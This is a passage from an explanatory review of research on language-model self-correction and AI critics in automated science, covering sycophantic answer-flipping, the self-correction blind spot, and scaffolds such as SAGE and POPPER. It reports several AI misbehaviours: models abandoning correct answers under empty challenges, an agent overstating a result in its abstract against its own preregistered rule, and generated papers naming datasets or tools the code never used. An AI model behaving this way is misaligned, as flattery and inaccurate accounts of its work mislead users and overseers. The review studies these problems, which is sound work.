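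Li also reports that the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the stronger DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. This is plausible, but DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Abandoning a correct answer

A model that doubts itself too readily is no better at self-critique than one that never doubts itself. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and then had each answer challenged, whether it was right or wrong. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a teacher had called the answer wrong. None contained an argument or new information about the question.

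Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers when challenged, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The drop varied widely with the wording of the challenge, from 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" to 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?".

All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But because 88.4% of its first answers were right, it changed more right answers than wrong ones overall, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

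Laban and colleagues interpret the changes as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to think. This makes their experiment a harsher test than a neutral request for a review. However, a research scaffold can create similar pressure if it requires the model to list the weaknesses of every draft, because the model then has to find something to object to even in sound work.

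### The state of the evidence in 2024

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model improved its best answers to general tasks by prompting itself for feedback under fair conditions. They consider a test fair if the model has no access to the correct answers and its first attempt gets as good a prompt and as much information as its revision. A system that searches the web only when it revises fails this standard because it could have searched before it answered.

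According to the survey, the models' main difficulty was producing reliable feedback themselves. They could generally use reliable feedback from other sources, such as the result of running their code. Training on large amounts of feedback also helped.

Kamoi and colleagues argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it only in some tasks, although many researchers had assumed this was true in general. One such task is making 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic, where a solution may be hard to find but anyone can check it by doing the calculation. Another is naming several politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. When a task has neither property, checking an answer can take as much knowledge as producing it.

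### Models that check themselves while they think

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They train many of these models by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program can grade. The models often check earlier steps as they reason, so much of the criticism happens before the user sees any answer.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured how this training affects a model's response to its own mistakes. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when it was in its own reply.

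Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 − a/b, where a is the model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply and b is its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 20% of its own errors and 80% of the user's has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so these models could often make the correction but did not start to without a prompt. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier work had improved self-correction without formally explaining why writing an error makes a model less likely to detect it.

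Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors in the user's message. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a blind spot of 68.9% on school mathematics, but a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right answer in 91.6% of cases when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message.

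Because planted errors may differ from a model's own, Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Attributing the errors to the user was not enough to make the models catch the rest, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models without planting errors. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, marked every point at which the model reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the later answers repeated the previous one, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

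The 90% is not a failure rate, because it includes rechecks that confirmed a correct answer. The small benefit from rechecking has more to do with the models doing it more on easy problems than on hard ones. The method also misses any correction made before the first complete answer. If a model fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, the correction shows up only as a better first answer.

These results overturn part of the earlier findings. Huang and colleagues found that a second look lowered accuracy, whereas all eight of these reasoning models gained a little from one. The experiments differ, however, because Huang and colleagues asked for a review after the model had finished. The finding that models miss many of their own mistakes has held up better, at least for mistakes that remain in the final answer. The warnings about oracle labels and weak first prompts concern experimental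 design, so they apply to any model. The FlipFlop results from 2023 do not show whether reasoning models still give in to an empty challenge. Tsui tested models from 2025 or earlier, as did Kang and colleagues, so their exact figures may not describe the much stronger models of late 2026.

### From a definite answer to the design of an experiment

Success in mathematics might not carry over to research, where a task can have many acceptable answers and several requirements at once. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a small task of this kind, writing new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs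 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and could not copy an existing question.

Only 59 of the models' 256 first attempts at writing questions were valid. The models then explained each failure, wrote themselves advice and tried again, which raised the average pass rate from 23% to 44%. This overstates their ability to correct themselves, because three judging models had already identified the failures, and the valid questions were not revised, so they could not be made worse. The gain was also much smaller when the models had to invent questions (from 17% to 28%) than when they could adapt existing trick questions.

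Weatherhead and colleagues sorted 120 failures into categories, and 97 recurred in the same category on a later attempt. For example, a model might explain that it had copied a known question and then copy another. Among the second attempts that failed, 89% repeated the original kind of fault when the model tried again without advice, and about 84% did so when it followed its own advice. Some repetition is likely by chance if one kind of failure is very common, and the judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.54). Still, the advice seems to have done little to prevent the fault it described, and the reasoning models had no advantage over the others.

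Judging the design of an experiment is even harder. A model can often check a mathematical answer without further judgement, for example by putting the solution back into the equation, but it has no equivalent way to check whether an outcome measure captures what the researcher cares about. The broken LSTM in the forecasting run was an easier case than most because it produced a suspiciously low score.

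Faults in an experiment's design are also often omissions. Each mistake in Tyen and colleagues' collection was in a particular step, which a critic could point to and a model could rewrite. A missing control group is not in any step, so to notice it a critic has to compare the experiment with a better one that nobody has described.

Models are also easier to train on mathematics problems than on experimental design. A program can mark the mathematics, so developers can reward a model for right answers millions of times. Experts may disagree about whether a design is sound, and a flaw may come to light only when someone else repeats the experiment. This lack of agreed answers also makes *f* and *b* hard to measure. For example, a revised experiment may add a stronger baseline but leave too little data for the final test, and someone then has to decide whether it has improved.

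Other evidence suggests that training can improve self-correction. Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. More than 98% of them came from outside mathematics, yet the model's blind spot on mathematics shrank considerably. A habit of rechecking can therefore spread from one subject to another. Parts of a design review, like the list of politicians, can also be split into separate questions, such as whether the test data overlap with the training data or whether every method had the same tuning budget. A model may be able to answer these reliably even if it cannot judge the whole design, provided the paper or the code contains the information.

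## Which techniques make a research system criticise itself?

A language model that is simply asked to check its work again gets no new information and often misses its mistake a second time. Developers of research systems have therefore built scaffolds that specify what the critic reads, what it must produce and what happens after the critique. In the loosest designs the critic only gives advice, while in the strictest the system can't accept a hypothesis until a number that software computes from the experiments passes a threshold.

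### Reviewers that give advice

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer assesses the paper after the system has written it, when a serious objection may mean repeating the experiments. Google's AI co-scientist applies criticism earlier, when it ranks the hypotheses it has proposed for a goal that scientists set. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* points out that these rankings rest on arguments, so the system doesn't keep a degree of belief in each hypothesis that experimental results could update.

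Most research systems also receive their topic from a person. Jr. AI Scientist, for example, extends an existing paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that chooses its own question within a broad area and takes advice from two critics. The research agent, which uses an OpenAI model, writes 15 to 17 candidate questions and sends its top five to the first critic, a different OpenAI model. The agent withholds its scores and its favourite so that the critic cannot just endorse them. The critic replies once, and the agent accepts or rejects each point with reasons.

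The second critic, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, receives the first draft of the paper with all the records of the run. It repeats the analysis, checks that the plans came before the results and writes a numbered list of findings. The agent then has two hours to respond.

Across five runs, the first critic raised 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. In every run, the critique changed the agent's method but not its choice of question. In a study estimating changes in crop diversity on Swiss farms, the agent switched its reference data from a computer-classified map to farmers' own declarations, because a method calibrated and validated on the same map would share the map's errors. The second critic later found a similar fault in the new design, which used one database of declarations both as the truth and as the labels for its simulated audit.

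The second critic reproduced the numbers in all five drafts and objected mainly to how they were interpreted. One study tested whether satellite data help to match wetlands that have similar water levels through the year. The agent had planned negative controls with shuffled satellite data, and these changed the result about as much as the real data did. It had written a rule for this case before it saw the results, but it didn't follow the rule in the abstract and reported a gain. After the review, the agent rewrote the abstract to state that a gain from the satellite data "was not established".

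The agent adopted 29 of the second critic's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. It may have done so because the advice was sound or because it was compliant. The loop did not include another review of the final versions, and Fujimura did not score the papers before and after the criticism, so the effect of the criticism on the papers' quality is unknown.

The agent was also supposed to put each question through six checks, but nothing enforced them. The instructions required a new technology, yet in one run the agent kept a question after noting that someone could have studied the mathematics before that technology existed.

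### Objections before the experiment runs

Criticism saves the most computing time when it comes before an experiment runs. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents, usually nine, with no central planner. Three analysts propose changes to a program, such as a model that predicts the properties of drugs, and six experiment agents carry them out. The proposals go on a shared forum, where other agents can object before an experiment agent runs them. When progress stalls, the agents reopen the discussion and can abandon a line of research or form new teams.

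An analyst must propose two experiments at a time, in different directions. It may not return to a range of settings that has already failed unless it states what is different this time.

On 24 biomedical tasks, the team's models reached the 74th percentile of the public leaderboards on average. A single agent with the same language model and the same computing time for experiments reached the 66th. To measure what the discussion contributed, Gao and colleagues switched off all comments on proposals and results. Performance fell on all four tasks they tried. On a task about how strongly drugs bind to blood proteins, the correlation between predictions and measurements fell from 0.873 to 0.714, while on one about communication between cells, the score fell only from 0.924 to 0.908. Each figure comes from a single run. Switching off comments also removed a way for the agents to tell one another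 about near misses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of criticism.

The system also questions its own successes. Every agent builds on the best program found so far, so a program that wins by luck distorts every later comparison. Let Δ be the improvement of a new program over the current best, and σ the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs repeatedly with different random seeds. The rule is:

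- If Δ is greater than 2σ, accept the new program.
- If Δ is between 0 and 2σ, run it again with another seed and accept it only if both runs beat the current best.
- If Δ is zero or negative, reject it.

One task was to train a small language model, scored in bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text. On this task σ was about 0.0007, so an improvement of 0.001 would have needed a second run.

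The second run removes only some of the luck. Suppose a change has no effect and the current best score comes from one typical run. Each of the three scores is then equally likely to be the worst, so the new program beats the old one in both runs a third of the time. The true rate should be lower, because a program usually becomes the current best by scoring above its own average.

### Several explanations for one failure

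A critic that comments freely on a failed experiment tends to settle on one cause. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, argue that this leads research agents into two opposite errors. Some keep adjusting the settings of a badly designed experiment, and others throw everything away and start again. Their system, SAGE, borrows Chamberlin's idea of several working hypotheses and applies it to the failure itself. It works in five steps:

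1. If the run produced no measurement at all, SAGE treats this as a fault in the code, repairs it and runs the experiment again.
2. Otherwise, it summarises how the score developed over successive attempts. One of its measures is 1 − (last gain / first gain), which counts only the attempts that improved the score. If the first gain was 10 points and the last was 1, this gives 0.9, a sign that progress has stalled.
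3. A language model proposes three to five explanations. Each has to cite evidence from the run, suggest a remedy and blame either the method or the design of the experiment. SAGE asks again if an explanation cites no evidence or if all of them blame the same thing.
4. A separate call to a model, with instructions to be sceptical, checks each explanation against its evidence, corrects its category if necessary and scores its severity from 0 to 1. SAGE treats the explanation with the highest score as the cause.
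5. A fixed rule converts the category and the score into an action.

| Severity | Fault in the method | Fault in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Adjust the settings | Adjust the settings |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Keep the hypothesis and change the method | Change the baselines or metrics |
| 0.8 or above | Abandon the hypothesis | Replace the experimental protocol |

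A sound experiment can also give a weak or negative result, which the rule might wrongly class as a failure. SAGE therefore uses another model call to assess whether the measurements are valid. If the call returns at least 60% confidence that they are, SAGE can refine the work but not abandon the hypothesis. It can change direction at most twice, after which it either writes up its best result or declines to write a paper.

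In one run, SAGE had to compare methods for forecasting seasonal data. The first program contained no code to start the experiment, so SAGE repaired it. The new run produced implausible values for a measure that divides each method's error by the error of a naive forecast. An agent that could only fix crashes would have stopped there, but SAGE traced the values to the denominator and corrected it.

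Ma and colleagues tested SAGE on 12 topics in five fields. They compared it with the second version of The AI Scientist and with a version of SAGE that had failure attribution switched off and reflected freely instead. SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 topics, and the freely reflecting version did so on five. Two of the reflecting version's failures came from technical faults unrelated to how it handled failure. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the reflecting version on five.

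A language model that did not know which system had produced which files then scored the code, the results and the papers out of 100:

| | SAGE | The AI Scientist, version 2 | SAGE without attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 67.5 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Running the code | 62.5 | 51.7 | 20.8 |
| Analysing the results | 34.6 | 39.2 | 21.7 |
| Overall | 52.0 | 48.2 | 24.8 |

A topic without a paper scored zero, so much of the reflecting system's deficit comes from work it never finished. SAGE's advantage over The AI Scientist is small and lies entirely in the code. Three researchers with machine learning doctorates ranked the systems in the same order on six topics, with scores of 5.67, 4.72 and 3.00 out of 10. A model applying a leading conference's standards gave every paper from SAGE and the reflecting system only 2 or 3 out of 10.

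It is less clear which part of the procedure helps. Ma and colleagues report that the complete system's papers scored between 5 and 8 on a scale designed for automated research. Papers scored between 5 and 7 without the separate critic, and between 3 and 7 with a single explanation. These ranges overlap heavily, and one of the complete system's papers scored 4 elsewhere in the same evaluation.

The severity scores also had less influence on what SAGE did than the table of actions suggests. Nearly all of them were either 0.72, for faults in the design, or at least 0.95, for faults in the method. Under the rule alone, SAGE would have abandoned its hypothesis after almost every fault in the method. The check on valid measurements prevented this 11 times, and SAGE abandoned hypotheses on only two topics.

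The score combines how serious a fault would be with how well the evidence supports it, so a serious but unlikely explanation could outrank a milder, more probable one. SAGE also has no step that tests the explanations against one another, such as a positive control, which can separate broken code from a false hypothesis. The next result is the only check on whether its diagnosis was right.

### Beliefs that only evidence can move

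SAGE diagnoses one failed run at a time. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, records the agent's beliefs and evidence about each hypothesis throughout a project. The agent must give reasons for its initial probability and name an observation that would test the hypothesis. It then marks each later piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.

The software enforces the remaining rules. An agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if its probability is at most 0.2. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis further, it has to shelve it and give a reason. An agent can refine a hypothesis or merge it with others only after at least one test of that hypothesis has produced evidence or a verdict. Each log entry is linked to the one before, and nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

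The protocol's developers tested it on questions about crystals. The agent had to work out which crystal structure a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable for each compound in a family, and why. In one family, two kinds of metal atom can be arranged in different patterns. The agent first gave a probability of 0.45 to the hypothesis that differences in these atoms' size and bonding could produce a particular pattern even when their charges were equal, then raised it to 0.83 after two tests. It lowered the probability of another hypothesis, based on a textbook electronic mechanism, from 0.50 to 0.14, and that of a refined version from 0.58 to 0.18.

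These figures come from the agent's own judgement; the protocol does not calculate them. A probability of 0.45 corresponds to odds of 0.82 to 1, and 0.83 to odds of 4.9 to 1, so the agent treated the two results as about six times as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. A reader who knows the tests can dispute that ratio, but could not have done so if the agent had written only that its results "supported" the hypothesis.

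The agent also certifies its own evidence: before a calculation can change a hypothesis's probability, the agent has to declare that the setup was adequate and the result valid, and nobody else checks this. In the main experiments, no hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured rigorously enough. It is impossible to tell which from the log. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging others began at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

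The agent without the protocol was almost certain to record no changes of belief, because a change counted only if a language model recognised it in the agent's free text. Under the protocol, any tool call that moved a probability counted automatically. The experiment shows that the protocol produces a record, but it did not measure whether the agent's conclusions were more often correct.

Weaker models also struggled to use the protocol. In three runs, GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 did calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

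### Tests with a fixed error rate

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, replace the agent's stated confidence with a statistical rule. They named their system POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) rather than the hypothesis itself, and counts a success as support for the hypothesis.

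A typical hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. One agent proposes a test of something that should hold if the gene has no such role, for example that its activity does not rise and fall with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent criticises and revises this proposal with the Self-Refine method. Another call to a language model then scores how relevant the test is to the hypothesis, and POPPER discards weak proposals. A second agent writes and runs the code for the test, which returns a p-value.

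POPPER may run up to five such tests and stop as soon as it has enough evidence. With ordinary p-values, stopping this way would produce more false positives, as it did for the imaginary researcher of Simmons and colleagues. To avoid this, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler stakes £1, receives the e-value in pounds, and stakes the whole amount on the next test, so the e-values multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of turning £1 into £10, whenever they decide to stop. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis only if the product of the e-values reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a rate of 10%.

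A p-value *p* is converted to an e-value *e* with the formula *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. Setting κ = 0.5, which matches the published example, gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of 0.5/√*p* is exactly 1.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
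| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 20.8 |

After two tests the product is below 10, so the system continues. The third test raises it above 10, and the system accepts the hypothesis. Unsuccessful tests count against the hypothesis, because any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1. Because the system can stop early, it needs stronger evidence than an ordinary test with the same error rate. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10, whereas the ordinary test needs only 0.10.

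In the published run on ZAP70, three tests gave p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, and one round returned no result. The reported product is 30.8, but the three p-values alone would give about 61, so the failed round seems to have counted as another p-value of 1.

The limit on false positives depends on three conditions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must also be true.
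- Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen. They must choose a test before they look at its data, and their training must not depend on those data.
- The decision to stop may depend only on the data used so far.

Software can enforce the third condition, but the first requires scientific judgement, and POPPER sometimes gets it wrong. In one run, it tested the hypothesis that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. The agent found very strong evidence that certain genetic variants affect the activity of RAB39A in one type of white blood cell. That could easily be true of a gene unrelated to interleukin-2, so the tiny p-value was irrelevant to the hypothesis.

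Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which removes any real relationship. Of the three benchmarks, DiscoveryBench covers six fields, and the other two concern genes that may regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. The table gives the percentage of false hypotheses that each version accepted when the intended limit was 10%.

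| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| With Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values, but it assumes that they are independent and that nobody stops testing early because of the results. On the two genetic benchmarks, POPPER's relevance checker mattered at least as much as its e-values, and so did the language model. These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The mathematics was the same with both models, so the weaker model must have broken the conditions that the mathematics requires.

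Testing on shuffled data cannot reveal every violation. The real datasets are public, and a language model may have read papers about them during training. It could then use what it read to choose tests that would succeed, which the second condition forbids. That information would not help on shuffled data, so the measured false-positive rate would still look correct.

POPPER accepted only 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses, yet the prompt for its final summary instructs the model to report a hypothesis as false whenever the tests fail to reach the threshold. Because the tests miss so many true hypotheses, "not shown" would be more accurate than "false".

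In a comparison on interleukin-2, nine computational biologists did two tasks each. POPPER had error rates similar to theirs and finished almost ten times faster, but 18 tasks are too few to show that it is as reliable as the experts.

Even when a system limits its false-positive rate (α) to 10%, most of the hypotheses it accepts can be false. Suppose it tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If it detects 60% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the 90 false ones, it accepts six true hypotheses and nine false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest correcting α for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters for automated research because a language model can propose hundreds of them.

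### Claims that lead back to a record

Even after a sound test, the system can report the result wrongly. Some scaffolds therefore require it to link each claim in the paper to the evidence. Fujimura's research agent has to keep a list of its claims, with the evidence for each and a note of whether it planned the analysis in advance. It also has to supply a single command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling a language model. In the wetlands study, this command reproduced the paper exactly, including the misleading abstract.

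SAGE applies a stricter rule to a smaller part of the paper. Before writing, it lists the numbers its experiments produced and tells the model to use only those in the tables. Afterwards, a program checks every number in the tables and replaces it with dashes if it is not within 1% of a measured value. This is one of the few checks in these systems that a persuasive but false explanation cannot affect.

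The program can make mistakes. An early version misread the commas in large numbers and blanked out 24 correct values in one paper. The program also does not change the rest of the text. One machine learning paper still gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 in a sentence, although the program had put dashes in the corresponding table cell because it could not verify the figure.

The check does not cover descriptions of the method. Ma and colleagues found papers from both SAGE and The AI Scientist that named software, models or statistical tests that the code had never used. One of SAGE's papers named an artificial dataset called Friedman-1, but the code had used data on house prices in California. Every number in that paper's tables could pass the check even though the paper names the wrong dataset.

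## How accurate are AI critics of research, and how often do they raise false alarms?

A scaffold can force a research system to answer every objection, but this helps only if the objections are right. Any flaw the critic misses stays in the report, and if the critic objects to sound work, the agent may repeat a good experiment or withdraw a true claim. Fujimura's agent adopted all 40 of its second critic's findings at least in part, so it would have had little protection against a critic that was often wrong.

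### When most objections are false alarms

A critic with respectable error rates can still be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. If the critic objects to 80% of the wrong claims (40) and 10% of the right ones (95), it raises 135 objections, and its precision is about 30%.

In general, if *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the critic's recall and *q* its false-alarm rate (the share of right claims to which it objects), then

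precision = *wr* / (*wr* + (1 − *w*)*q*).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Critic and claims | Correct objections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The critic finds every error | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| The critic objects to 1% of right claims | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Half of the claims are wrong | 400 | 50 | 89% |

When errors are rare, a developer gains far more by reducing false alarms than by raising recall. The critic is right more often when it passes a claim than when it flags one. Of the 865 claims it does not flag, only ten (1.2%) are wrong.

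The critic's precision falls with each round of review. Suppose the system corrects the 40 errors, ignores the false alarms and resubmits the work with ten errors remaining. At the same rates, the second review finds eight of them and raises 99 false alarms, a precision of 7%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the critic has already missed these ten errors once. A scaffold that repeats the review until the critic raises no objections will end up acting mostly on false alarms.

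The share of wrong claims also changes as authors start to use the same tools. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports a search for counterexamples in mathematics preprints. It found a major error, meaning a central claim that needs reworking, in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the fall, although the second figure is only two papers. At those rates, a critic with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 34% on the older papers and 11% on the newer ones.

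### How testers decide what counts as an error

Measuring recall requires a list of the real errors, and testers can get an exact list by planting the errors themselves. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) inserted logical contradictions into conference papers, and argues that benchmarks should test whether a model detects errors rather than how closely it imitates human reviews. Contradictions are unambiguous errors, but they may be unusually easy to find, since a critic can detect them by comparing two passages. Not all errors produce contradictions. The Duke team that kept only the best-fitting samples, for example, could have described its results without contradicting itself.

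Papers that their authors later corrected or withdrew contain natural errors. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested several models on 245 papers withdrawn from a preprint server, using other models to judge whether each critic had found the problem. OpenAI's o3 did best. However, a model may have read the withdrawal notice during training and remember the fault. Such tests also cover only errors that somebody noticed, so a high score does not show that a critic can find errors that everyone overlooks.

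Testers can look for signs that an AI reviewer has already encountered the papers it judges. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which compares successive versions of AI reviewers, includes a test that gives the models only titles. Sixty belong to papers on which ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had already decided, 30 to new submissions and 20 to papers that do not exist. A model that does well only on the first group has probably encountered those papers before. The invented titles test whether a model responds as if it recognises a paper when it cannot.

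The third standard, agreement with expert reviewers, is the weakest because experts agree so little. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, one human reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement on how papers compare, and 0 is none.) Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a single human on the same papers. The model therefore predicts human opinion better than a human does, which is useful to a conference. This doesn't show that the model is right about the papers, since the reviewers could share a blind spot and the model could have learned it from them.

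A model can also match human reviewers' scores while missing many of the weaknesses they raise. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared AI and human reviews of 1,404 conference submissions. Individual models agreed with human scores as well as other humans did, but even a panel of eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses the humans raised.

### From SPOT to the tests of autumn 2026

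In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The benchmark's developers checked the errors with the papers' authors and human annotators. The best model found 21.1% of the errors. Its precision was 6.1%, meaning that about one in 16 of its objections matched an error in the benchmark.

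Later that year, *To Err Is Human* (2025) reported a precision of 83.2% for a checker built on GPT-5, based on human experts confirming about 263 of the 316 objections they examined. The checker looked for objective mistakes and ignored matters of judgement such as novelty, importance and style. Across 2,500 papers from three machine-learning venues, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, of which about 3.9 would be real if the precision was the same throughout.

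Most of the gap between 6.1% and 83.2% probably comes from how an error was defined. SPOT counts an objection as correct only if it matches one on its list of known errors, so a critic that finds a different, real mistake loses precision. The experts who checked the GPT-5 system accepted any real mistake, and most papers seem to contain a few. They also read the system's argument before judging each objection, and a confident argument may have persuaded some of them. A research system needs a critic whose objections are true and also matter to the conclusion.

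Two studies from October 2026 planted errors in journal articles and got very different results. One, on clinical trials, extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers assessed three articles without knowing that they contained deliberate errors, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, from a Polish technology site, reports that the human reviewers found 27% of the errors. The 15 language models in the new study found 53% to 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest, and took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

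Memory is unlikely to explain much of Claude Opus 5.5's success. The 2008 experiment is well known, so the models could have read about its planted errors during training, but Claude Opus 5.5's recall reached 99% on more recent papers. The comparison with humans is less reliable, because the 2008 reviewers were writing ordinary reviews, and a busy reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. All these percentages also measure only recall. A critic could reach 96% by objecting to nearly everything, and an editor would need the false-alarm rate to know whether this one did.

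The other study, *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), did look at how critics treat sound work. Hamroun had four models review each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The weakest model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the best detected 60.5%.

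Hamroun treats the harsh verdicts as a sign of low specificity, which means too many false alarms. This is reasonable but not certain, because articles accepted by *Nature* can still have faults, and some of the requested revisions may have been justified. The gap between the models is a more serious problem. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. At least one of these models must have set its threshold badly wrong, and the second model's verdicts could not help an editor tell the articles apart.

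It is unclear why recall was so much higher in the medical study. Two of Hamroun's four models were open-weight, and these tend to be weaker than the best proprietary models. The flaws Hamroun planted came from many fields, whereas clinical trials follow standard rules on randomisation and blinding that a model can check one by one. A general review may also mention only a few main concerns, so a critic might have noticed the planted flaw but left it out. This suggests that a research system could easily improve its critic by giving it a checklist for the type of study instead of asking for a general review.

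### Good reviews and insensitive scores

Some of the strongest evidence for AI critics comes from comparing the quality of whole reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two conflicting comparisons from 2026. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

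A review can be thorough, clear and helpful and still miss the one mistake that invalidates the paper, so researchers have to test separately whether errors change a critic's verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested this by putting wrong numbers into the text of 60 real papers. A reader could have caught most of these errors by checking the tables. When a model scored one version of a paper at a time, five wrong numbers hardly changed the score. Claude Haiku and Sonnet gave most papers a 4 on a scale of 1 to 10, and even removing the experiments made little difference.

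The result changed when the judge models saw the clean and altered versions side by side. In a pilot with 220 judgements, they chose the clean paper 88% to 94% of the time, and their reasons showed that they had compared the versions and checked the derived numbers. So the models could do this check, but they did not do it when asked for a score. A research system that reduces its critic's opinion to a number, and publishes if the number is high enough, may be discarding the most useful part of the review.

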